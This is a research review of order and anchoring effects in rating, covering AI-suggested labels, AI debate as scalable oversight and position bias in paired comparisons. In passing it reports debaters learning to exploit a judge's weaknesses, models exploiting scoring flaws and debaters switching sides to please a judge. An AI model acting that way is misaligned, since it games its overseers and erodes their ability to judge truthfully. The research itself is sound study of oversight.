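Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, describes a classic demonstration of anchoring. Half of an audience is asked whether Elvis was older or younger than 45 when he died, and the other half is asked the same question with the age 75. Everyone then estimates his age at death, and the half that heard 45 tends to give lower answers. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they heard and adjust too little. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor, which casts doubt on that explanation but not on the effect itself.

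An early verdict can also steer a rater's reading. A critique of a response's second paragraph draws her attention there, and she may then miss an error in the fifth. Steering can also help, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that AI suggestions were most useful when they reduced the work of checking, for instance by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis.

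Finally, the suggested label may be good evidence. The numbers in the Elvis questions carry no useful information, but a label from a model that is usually right does, and a rater who changes her mind because of it may be reasoning well. Under Bayes' rule, that label should count equally whether she sees it before or after reading the output. If the timing changes her final label, something other than the evidence is affecting her judgment, such as anchoring or a change in what she reads.

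### An invented example

Suppose raters choose between two possible labels and are 80% accurate alone. With a suggestion on the screen, they are 95% accurate when it is right and 55% accurate when it is wrong. If s is the share of suggestions that are right, their accuracy is:

0.95 × s + 0.55 × (1 − s) = 0.55 + 0.40 × s

This exceeds 0.80 only if s is above 0.625, so the suggestions help only if more than 62.5% of them are right.

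The kinds of errors also change. The table is based on the assumptions that 90% of suggestions are right and that unassisted raters are no more likely to make mistakes on items the model gets wrong than on other items.

| Out of 1,000 labels | Raters alone | Raters with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 910 |
| Wrong, although the model was right | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong in the same way as the model | 20 | 45 |

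The suggestions remove more than half of the errors but more than double the number of errors that copy the model. A reward model can learn these shared errors as though they were human preferences.

Majority voting also doesn't remove errors that raters share. If five unassisted raters label each item and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. When raters see a suggested label, the majority is right 99.9% of the time if the suggestion is right, but only 59% if it is wrong. With five raters voting, the suggestions must be right more than 86% of the time to improve on the unassisted majority.

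The fall from 80% to 55% could come from anchoring or from sensible trust in the model. A rater who adopted every suggestion from a 90% accurate model would be right 90% of the time, which is better than working alone, but would be wrong every time the model was. The rise in agreement from 74% to 90% in the example also fits both anchoring and useful help.

A cleaner test would attach random labels to the items and tell the raters that the labels are random. A rater who treats suggestions only as evidence would stay at 80% accuracy whether the label was right or wrong. Any gap between the two cases would come from seeing the label.

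### Labels suggested by a language model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions and some without. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes about health and vaccine decisions, choosing from 20 labels. When raters could not see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When raters could see them, the majority applied 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Assuming the suggestions did not stop raters from choosing any label they would have chosen anyway, the majority accepted 68% to 78% of the suggested labels it would otherwise have left out.

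The task had no answer key, so these figures do not show whether the raters became more or less accurate. With 20 labels to remember, a suggestion may have reminded them of one they had overlooked. Suggestions still had a large effect on the dataset. The label "Basing decisions on data" applied to four quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. All five raters also agreed far more often when they saw a suggestion (28% to 38% of the time, compared with 8% without one). As with a shared item order, higher agreement does not show that the labels are better.

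The suggestions also made the models look better, although only the labels used to grade them had changed. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unwarranted labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the same comparison.

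Tasks with known answers let researchers tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In one of the experiments closest to ordinary rating work, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. One group worked without AI help, and nine others saw different parts of an AI system's fact-check. The groups averaged 72 people. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the system had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

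Xu and colleagues gave people two possible answers from GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. The 122 questions came from tasks such as reading long texts and detecting deception, and the model had low confidence on all of them. The table gives the change in human accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people who had no help.

| What people saw before answering | AI right | AI wrong |
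|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected evidence (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | About +13 to +15 | A significant fall |
| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |

The first two rows suggest that seeing a system's verdict and reasoning affects people differently from seeing the evidence alone. The evidence guided their reading and raised their overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the reasoning and verdict produced larger gains when the system was right, but losses when it was wrong left no significant overall improvement. Similarly, in the invented example, suggestions that were right 60.5% of the time would leave raters at 79% accuracy, just below their unassisted level.

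Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment after the pool of raters had gained practice. The evidence no longer helped the raters, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate. The more accurate raters are on their own, the more accurate the suggestions must be to help them. If the raters in the invented example were 90% accurate alone and nothing else changed, the suggestions would have to be right more than 87.5% of the time.

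In Xu and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They treat the lack of a significant gain when the model's main answer was wrong as evidence of over-reliance. But wrong suggestions did not lower accuracy on average, so that term overstates the harm. One of the two suggestions may have been correct even when the model's main answer was wrong. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. If the model listed its likelier answer first, some of that preference was reasonable.

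Legal reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also gained more from the AI system's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. They caught most of the wrong recommendations but accepted some.

Whether people catch a wrong suggestion depends partly on how easy it is to check. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They rejected 82% of figures with a spelling or digit error, but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules. Every participant saw suggestions, so some of those who missed the harder errors might have made the same mistake without one. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

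Raters can accept a suggestion to avoid extra work, even when it hasn't anchored their judgment. Half of the participants in that experiment had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions as a result.

AI judges can also follow an earlier verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added details of earlier attempts, including a previous score, to the judges' instructions. On a classification task with human labels as the answer key, the added details blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10.18% of correct judgements into the wrong label that the researchers had assigned. Neither figure measures the effect on human raters.

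### Early successes and failures

To test the effect of first impressions of a tool, *Bias in the Loop* made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. These first suggestions made no meaningful difference to how accurately participants judged the remaining seven, or to how often they accepted wrong suggestions.

Other experiments have found an effect. *Bias in the Loop* cites a 2021 study in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which people relied more on an AI system after a run of correct advice. These participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

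Feedback may explain some of the difference. Raters who do not notice that an early suggestion is wrong have no reason to trust the next one less, and the participants who checked emissions figures missed most of the rule-based errors. Preference labels often have no correct answer, so bad early suggestions may do little to make raters more careful.

### Help before or after the material

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 278 people considered four products that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy. They read each product's description, then either an AI summary followed by four customer reviews or the reviews followed by the summary, and rated the product after each stage. The researchers made positive and negative versions of real Amazon summaries by reversing their verdicts, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

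The table shows how far the summary moved attitudes in its own direction, on a five-point scale. The figures are for a person with an average earlier rating and follow from Wang and colleagues' estimates.

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

The reviews had about the same influence in either position, so final ratings should have leaned further towards the summary when it came first. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

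This result fits poorly with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency when people give a rating after each item. Wang and colleagues interpret it as anchoring, but someone who has just read the reviews has less to learn from a summary that is supposed to describe them, so she could reasonably give it less weight. Using two independent sources would test anchoring better.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a second comparison, from sleep medicine. Scorers marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, with AI help either from the start or as a later quality check. The later check improved one measure of the accuracy of their counts about fourfold and reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points. However, it also gave scorers a second look at the recording, which alone could improve the counts. Timing had no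 significant overall effect on how accurately they identified individual events. Many scorers still preferred help from the start because they thought it made them faster and more confident.

Comparable experiments with raters of AI outputs are hard to find. Jain and colleagues varied what raters saw but not when they saw it. There also seem to be no published tests that compare showing a critique before and after the output, or a summary before and after the full response. Suffel's *Anchor-In-The-Loop* describes an experiment that will compare advice shown before and after a person makes their own judgement, but the task is forecasting and the results are not yet available.

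Theory doesn't clearly predict whether a critique lowers ratings more when raters see it before the response or after. In the belief-adjustment model, an objection weakens a strong belief more than a weak one, so a critique should lower the rating of a good-looking response most when the rater has already formed a high opinion of it. But a critique shown first could lower the rating more if the rater then reads the whole response looking for faults. An experiment would need to use the same critiques in both positions, including some that are wrong.

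### Recording the rater's own judgement first

One remedy is to ask raters for their own judgement before showing them the AI system's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI. It also cites an experiment in which people with more time were less inclined to accept an AI recommendation over their own knowledge.

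In one experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI system was right on 92.5% of pairs. Each person judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the AI verdict visible from the start, and 40 under a judgement-first procedure. There, they saw the AI verdict only if it contradicted their answer, and they could then change it.

| Final answers, as a share of all pairs | AI verdict visible from the start | Own answer first |
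|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong, although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong in the same way as the AI | 2.1% | 2.8% |

People were more accurate under both procedures than when working alone, and the small difference in overall accuracy between the two procedures was not significant. The judgement-first procedure did not reduce the errors that people shared with the AI system. In about two thirds of those cases, people had made the same mistake before seeing any advice, so they saw no disagreement that could alert them to it. The AI system was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs that each person judged under each procedure, so the estimates in the bottom row are less certain than the others.

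In the same figures, people switched from their first answer in 44% of disagreements with the AI system. They switched about 59% of the time when the AI system was right and they were wrong, and about 16% of the time when the reverse was true. So people could often tell good advice from bad, but they kept a wrong answer in about four out of ten cases where the AI system had the right one.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people reject more correct advice. The increase in rejection appears only when counting just the pairs where advice was shown. Under the judgement-first procedure, people saw advice only on pairs where their first judgement differed from the AI's, and rejection is most likely on those pairs. Across all pairs, they rejected fewer correct AI verdicts than people who saw the verdict from the start.

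The experiment used photographs of faces. A rater who has written a paragraph defending her preference may find it harder to change her mind than someone who has pressed a key, but the experiment did not test this.

Asking raters for a judgement before showing them a recommendation is useful even if their final judgement is no more accurate. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order to measure the recommendation's effect. If a person sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, researchers cannot tell whether she would have made the same choice alone. A developer who keeps both answers can train on the independent one and use the other to find mistakes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling multilingual text, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own judgements. The labels revealed some cases that the annotators had missed, including an Italian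 sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that needed the label "vegetarian".

The main drawback is that raters have to do the whole task without help. That matters less if suggestions do not save time, and they did not in Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, where unassisted raters averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 to 91 seconds for those who saw suggestions. The assisted raters also had to answer a question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the difference. A second look adds time, but a developer can limit it to disagreements, which occurred on only about 15% of the face pairs. Disagreements would be much more common on a subjective task like the one with the community quotes.

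*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that hiding the AI system's scores removes anchoring but leaves raters without help. It proposes that people decide what information a good answer needs, and that an AI system then checks which outputs contain it. People set the standard without seeing a proposed verdict, but the AI system can still be wrong about whether an output contains the information.

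Developers can look for anchoring risks before they collect labels. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts a 12-item list from business decisions. Two of the items cover whether workers might focus too much on a reference point and whether the task reveals other people's evaluations. If either applies, Draws and colleagues advise measuring the bias, changing the design or documenting the problem for later users of the data. A suggested label clearly fits the first of these items, but developers cannot use the checklist to measure how much harm the label does.

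Planted errors can help to measure that harm. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends planting wrong labels among the suggestions and rewarding raters who catch them. It also recommends comparing labels that people have verified with labels they produced entirely by hand. On items with known answers, these two checks would give real values for the 55% and 80% in the invented example. A developer who also measured raters' accuracy when the suggestions are right could work out how good the suggestions need to be before raters should see them.

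## Does the first or the last speaker gain in an AI debate?

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A judge who could not find the flaw in an expert's argument may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

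Researchers have started to train models through debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites two experiments from 2026. In one, debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring. In the other, it raised accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

If a judge favours one speaking slot, the debater in that slot will win some debates it should have lost. Experiments have had conflicting results about which slot judges favour. People who judged debates about detective stories favoured the first speaker, while an AI judge of moral debates favoured the second. In both experiments, something other than speaking order could explain the result.

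### Two formats

In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying in the same round. In a simultaneous debate, both sides have seen only the earlier rounds when they write. The judge reads one side before the other in both formats, but the debaters get different chances to answer each other, as the table shows for a three-round debate.

| | Sequential | Simultaneous |
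|---|---|---|
| Arguments the debater shown first can answer | 2 | 2 |
| Arguments the debater shown second can answer | 3 | 2 |
| Arguments that nobody answers | 1, from the second speaker | 2, one from each side |
| Can researchers swap the order? | No | Yes |

In a simultaneous debate, researchers can show either argument in a round first, because neither responds to the other. Both may respond to earlier rounds, but the judge still reads those rounds first. In a sequential debate, the second argument may reply to the first, so swapping them can confuse the judge. Suppose the opener says that a bus ticket proves the suspect's alibi, and the opponent replies that the ticket is from the day before. If researchers showed the reply first, the judge would read an objection to a ticket that nobody had mentioned.

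### 369 judges and four detective stories

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four short mysteries with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, for a total of roughly 610 to 830 words. There was one unmanipulated debate for each story, plus 64 versions in which one side used a manipulative style.

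Each of the 369 participants read one of these 68 debates without seeing the original story, then chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. They earned an extra $0.50 for a correct choice. Speaking first helped the correct side even more in the unmanipulated debates.

| Judges | Right when the correct side spoke first | Right when it spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| All 369 | 63% | 41% |
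| The 72 who read unmanipulated debates | 75% | 32% |

The 95% interval for the overall gap runs from about 12 to 32 points. The debater who spoke first won about 61% of all verdicts and 71% of those on unmanipulated debates. Participants could reopen earlier turns before they voted, so forgetting the opening probably had little effect. Interpreted as a primacy effect, the result fits the belief-adjustment model only if the debates count as short and simple.

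### The order or the case?

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the correct side opened in two stories and spoke second in the other two, which they state separates speaking order from other influences. This stops speaking order from favouring the truth across the whole experiment, but within each story the same side opened in every version. In the story about the missing diamond necklace, for example, judges always read the case against the guilty Fiona Duncan before the case against the innocent Colonel Barrow. The opener may therefore have won because it spoke first or because it had the better case.

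A little algebra shows why the results can't settle this. Let s be the strength of the correct side's case and f the benefit of speaking first, both in log-odds. The log-odds that a judge picks the correct side are then:

- s + f if the correct side speaks first;
- s − f if it speaks second.

In the unmanipulated debates, these come to about 1.1 and −0.7. The two averages fit s being 0.2 in every story and f being 0.9, which would give the opener a 71% chance of winning an evenly matched debate. They fit equally well if f is zero and s is 1.1 in the two stories where the correct side opened and −0.7 in the other two.

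The results for individual stories, shown in the table, offer some clues. The human results cover only the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The AI results come from six models that judged the unmanipulated debates. The last column shows what share of the website's readers, who had the whole story, voted each suspect guilty.

| Story | Correct side spoke | People right | AI judges right | Readers' guilty votes: culprit, innocent suspect |
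|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 3 of 6 | 82%, 34% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 2 of 6 | 58%, 55% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 | 66%, 48% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 | 88%, 25% |

The first speaker won clearly in three stories and received 49% of the votes in the fourth. If each story counts as one observation, the first speaker's average share of the vote is about 65%, with a 95% interval from roughly 48% to 81%, which just includes an even split. The published p-value, below 0.001, is based on treating the 369 participants as independent tests of speaking order, but they judged only four match-ups between suspects.

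The correct side may simply have had better material in the stories where it spoke first, and the participants' explanations give some support to this. Physical evidence was the main reason for 53 verdicts in the two stories where the correct side opened, and for only three in the other two. In the necklace story, heel marks in the bedroom carpet pointed to the culprit. Of the 34 people who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story, 29 were right, compared with four of the other 16.

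Two other comparisons suggest that speaking first was itself an advantage. Readers of the full stories found the trophy thief much easier to identify than the necklace thief, but debate judges did better on the necklace, where the correct side spoke first. In the unmanipulated debates, people chose the first speaker in 51 of 72 verdicts, while the six AI judges did so in only nine of 24. If the first speakers' arguments had been plainly better, the AI judges should have chosen those speakers more often.

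Neither comparison is decisive, because the debates may have left out clues that readers of the full story used, and AI judges have order effects of their own. On balance, speaking first probably helped, but four stories provide very little evidence of how much.

Swapping the speaking order would test this directly, and these debates seem well suited to it. Each debater had instructions to answer a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation and ignore its exact wording. Researchers could therefore reverse the order within each pair of opening accounts, arguments and rebuttals, perhaps with small edits, and every rebuttal would still come after the accusation it answers.

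If speaking first caused the gap, Fiona Duncan's accuser would lose votes by speaking second, and Colonel Barrow's accuser would gain votes by speaking first. If the strength of the case caused it, each accuser's share of the vote would be about the same in either order. With the 369 participants divided evenly between the two orders, a true difference of 15 percentage points between the orders would be statistically significant about four times in five.

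### An AI judge that favoured the second speaker

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Four models debated 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas and none with an agreed answer. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

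In the sequential format, each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once. That gave 290 verdicts for each of the six pairings. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145 times, and about 162 wins (56%) would have been statistically significant. The second speaker won more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Differences in skill can't explain this, because each model opened half of the debates in each of its pairings.

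The second speaker had two advantages. Its closing argument could expose a flaw that the opener had no chance to repair, and the judge read that argument last. A judge swayed by the extra reply may be reasoning well, but favouring an argument because it came last would be an order effect. Researchers can't separate the two by swapping the arguments in this format, because the second speaker always has both advantages.

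Simultaneous debates can separate the effect of being shown last from the effect of having an extra reply. In these debates, the side shown last has no extra reply, so any advantage it has must come from its position. If, for example, that side won half of the simultaneous debates while the second speaker won 60% of the sequential ones, the extra reply would be the likely cause of the difference. Carro and colleagues ran simultaneous debates with the same models, judge and questions, and showed the judge each one in both orders. They averaged the two orders to cancel position bias, but the same data could show whether the judge preferred the side shown last.

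A third possible explanation is that openers may often have left the easier case to their opponents. The opener chose its side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own view. Models often switched sides to please this judge, but the actual judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. Models were also less persuasive when they argued against their own views.

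The opening model chose its side, which could matter a great deal because the judge tended to favor one answer whoever defended it. In the sequential debates, an average of 86% of its verdicts on each question went to the same answer. If, hypothetically, the second speaker was left with the judge's preferred answer in 60% of debates, it would win about 57% of the time (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14) without any order effect. That would be enough to pass the significance test. Letting each model open once doesn't solve the problem, because the opener still chooses its side each time.

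### Comparing the two results

The experiments differ in almost every respect that might affect the answer.

| | Liu and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 369 people | One AI model |
| Questions | Four mysteries with known culprits | 145 questions with no agreed answer |
| Length of a debate | About 610 to 830 words | Up to about 1,200 words |
| Second speaker's closing turn | Answers a planned accusation, with no new evidence | Answers everything the opener has said |
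| Who won more often | The opener, with 61% of verdicts | The second speaker, in five of six pairings |

The difference in the closing turn may matter most. In the detective debates, the second speaker came last but gained almost nothing from hearing the first, because both rebuttals answered accusations fixed in advance. Those debates were closer to the simultaneous format than their alternating turns suggest. In the moral debates, the second speaker had an extra reply. Both results could therefore be correct. The first speaker may have a modest advantage when replies are equal, and an extra closing reply may outweigh it.

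Whether the judge is a person or an AI could also explain the difference. People leaned towards the first speaker in the unmanipulated detective debates. On the same debates, the six AI judges leaned towards the second speaker, although with 24 verdicts this could easily be chance.

AI judges also differ in which position they favour when the format stays the same. The small open models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* favoured whichever argument came first, although the debates were simultaneous. Even with no instructions about what to believe beforehand, the Llama judge was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second.

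Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect in the same debates. When its instructions gave it a correct general belief about the topic, it was right 90.9% of the time when the correct argument came first and 96.0% when it came second. Different AI judges have therefore favoured the first speaker, the last speaker or neither, so they are a poor guide to what people will do.

The content of the debates may also matter. A judge can look for the clue that solves a detective story, but a moral dilemma has no such clue, so the judge may rely on its own views, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have done. Testing this would require the same judges to read both kinds of debate in the same format.

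### Simultaneous debate as a remedy

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both avoided giving one debater the last reply. According to Carro and colleagues, the two debaters wrote each round at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds, and the researchers then swapped the order of the arguments within each round. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach the right answer. Because each side was shown first equally often, a preference among judges for the first or last position can't explain these gains.

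*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used the same method with human judges, partly because of the earlier result for second speakers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about science and technology. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market (true), or only funded research into them and then gave up (false).

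Ninety-two people picked a statement before and after reading one of these debates. With swapped arguments, their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

The size of that rise is less certain. Two other groups also answered individually after reading a debate and before discussing it with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% among 127 people and from 50% to 54% among 105, but neither increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. A rise of about 10 points is therefore a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16 points in the first group.

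The published results for people combine the two orders, so they don't show whether the argument read first or last had an advantage. Splitting the group of 92 by order would reliably detect only a gap of about 29 points or more. Using all 324 people would lower that threshold to about 16 points, less than the 22-point gap in the detective debates. This analysis would be one of the best available tests of order among human judges of AI debates, and it would need no new participants.

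In a simultaneous debate, both closing arguments go unanswered, so either side can save a misleading claim for the end. Liu and colleagues limited this risk by banning new evidence from the rebuttals, and the same rule could apply to simultaneous debate. Debaters also have to wait a round before answering a point, which may make a short debate less useful to the judge.

A developer who only wants to rank debaters could keep the sequential format and have each one speak first equally often. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, o3 ranked first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats. The two weakest models swapped ranks, with GPT-4o ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash in simultaneous debates and slightly behind it in sequential ones.

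### Do judges resist a manipulation they notice?

The 64 manipulated detective debates give some evidence on whether judges spot unfair tactics and discount them. In the anchoring versions, one side opened its argument with a chosen interpretation of the facts and returned to it in the rebuttal as the standard by which the judge should weigh everything else. The manipulation changed the wording but not the speaking order, so any effect would be anchoring, not an order effect as defined here.

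Anchoring moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an estimated 9.2 points (95% interval −2.4 to 20.4), but only 74 people read these versions, too few to establish whether the tactic worked. The estimates for the other three tactics were similar, at 7.1 points for faulty logic, 7.2 for jargon and 11.1 for extra length. None of the four was statistically significant on its own.

Pooling all four tactics gave a clearer result, a shift of 8.6 points with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Judges chose the opener 66.9% of the time when it used a manipulative style and 49.7% when its opponent did, and the estimated shift is half that difference. Both sides of every story used each tactic in turn, so differences between the stories can't explain this result, though they might explain the result for speaking order.

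The 8.6 points may still be more than such tactics usually achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of the six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Manipulating the opener's case also did not raise its share above the 70.8% it received in the unmanipulated debates, although that baseline is imprecise because it comes from only 72 judges.

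After voting, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating and which side seemed more biased. Of the 297 who read a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the manipulated side. Those 88 had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a tactic may lead people to discount the argument.

The causation could also be reversed, with people more willing to call a side biased because they had just rejected it. After debates to which the researchers had added no bias, 49% of participants still reported some, compared with 55% after manipulated debates. Only six of the 74 people who read an anchoring version identified that tactic.

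Knowing about such tactics did not seem to help either. People who said they were familiar with the tactic used in their debate followed the manipulated side as often as others did. The 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Even if these judges had really resisted the manipulation, they would not have been more accurate overall, because the manipulated side was defending the truth in half of the debates. A judge who discounts every argument that sounds manipulative will sometimes reject the correct answer. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were right about the culprit 52% of the time, and the others 51%.

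Researchers could test whether noticing a tactic changes verdicts by warning a random half of the judges about it before they read the debate. In the same experiment, they could warn some judges that speaking order may affect them, and show every debate in both orders to see whether the warning reduces the difference in verdicts between the two orders.

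## What do randomised orders repair, and what do they leave?

Randomising the order of the material is the usual defence against order effects. It stops any response or system from benefiting, on average, from its position. But individual labels still depend on order, and even in a perfectly balanced design, raters look less responsive to quality than they are. This distortion is negligible if raters favour one position as slightly as the largest human datasets suggest, but it is severe for some AI judges.

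### Four ways to set the order

"Random order" can describe several designs, which remove different errors.

| Design | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order, shared by all raters | An advantage for one system over many items | The same shift in every label for an item | Almost none |
| A separate random order for each rater | The shared shift, as the number of raters grows | Chance imbalance between the orders | Software that shuffles for each rater |
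| Counterbalancing | Chance imbalance between the orders | The shift in each single label | Planning, and an even number of raters per pair |
| Both orders of every pair for the same rater | Differences between the people who see each order | Memory of the earlier verdict | Twice as many judgements |

Suppose ten raters compare two equally good responses, and each has a 61% chance of picking whichever comes first. If the developer tosses one coin to set the order for all ten, the response shown first will get 61% of the votes on average. Over thousands of pairs, each system comes first about half the time, so none gains overall. But the votes on each pair still tend to show a false preference, and adding raters who see the same order only makes it look more certain, as with the translation scores that Mathur and colleagues studied.

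Tossing a coin for each rater removes the order effect on average. But with only ten raters, about a third of the time one response will come first for at least seven of them. If the split is seven to three, that response's expected share of the votes is 54%. Counterbalancing assigns five raters to each order, which returns the expected share to 50%.

Long sessions are harder to balance because 50 items have far too many possible orders to use them all. A small set of orders can still remove much of the imbalance. With four items, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each item in each position once and directly after every other item once. Rotating a single list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) balances the positions but not which item follows which. B follows A in three of those four orders, so a contrast effect from A would affect B more than the other items.

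### What repeated pairs can detect

Raters often change their verdicts when they see a pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Comparing swapped repeats with repeats in the original order separates order effects from this inconsistency. If p and q are again the chances that a rater picks response A when it comes first and second, and her two choices are independent, the expected flip rates are:

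- after a swap, p(1 − q) + q(1 − p);
- in the same order, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two orders.

The first rate minus the second is (p − q)², the square of the order effect. If the responses are equally good and raters pick the response shown first 61% of the time, the rates are 52.4% and 47.6%. A 22-point order effect adds only about 5 points to the flip rate. A developer would need roughly 1,700 repeats of each kind to detect it reliably.

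Showing raters the same pair twice is a much better way to find opposing biases that cancel out in the totals. If every rater always chooses her favoured side, all the verdicts will change when the order is swapped, and none will change when it stays the same.

### Adding position to the Bradley–Terry model

Sports statisticians met a similar problem in home advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits Davidson and Beaver (1977) with a version of the model that multiplies the home team's strength by a constant. As *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains, the multiplier becomes an added term on the log scale. If d is the quality gap in A's favour and b is the advantage of the first slot, the log-odds that a rater picks A are:

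- d + b when A comes first;
- d − b when A comes second.

If response A deserves to win 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. The raters pick the first of two equal responses 61% of the time, so showing A first multiplies its odds by 0.61/0.39, or 1.56.

| Where A appears | Odds that A wins | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 1.5 × 1.56 = 2.35 | 70% |
| Always second | 1.5 ÷ 1.56 = 0.96 | 49% |
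| First half of the time | | 59.5% |

A developer who always showed A first would estimate a quality gap of 0.85, more than twice the true gap of 0.41. One who always showed A second would conclude that B was slightly better. The balanced design gives an estimate of 0.39, close to the true gap.

A fitted position term can recover the true gap between two systems from labels in both orders. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that some designs don't need both orders of each pair. Suppose raters always see system X before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z. The true gaps from X to Y and from Y to Z add up to the true gap from X to Z. If position adds b to each measured gap, the sum of the first two is too large by 2b and the direct X-to-Z measurement is too large by b, so the difference between them is b. If raters really had circular preferences, this method would mistake them for a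 position effect. With only two systems and one order, no analysis can separate position from quality.

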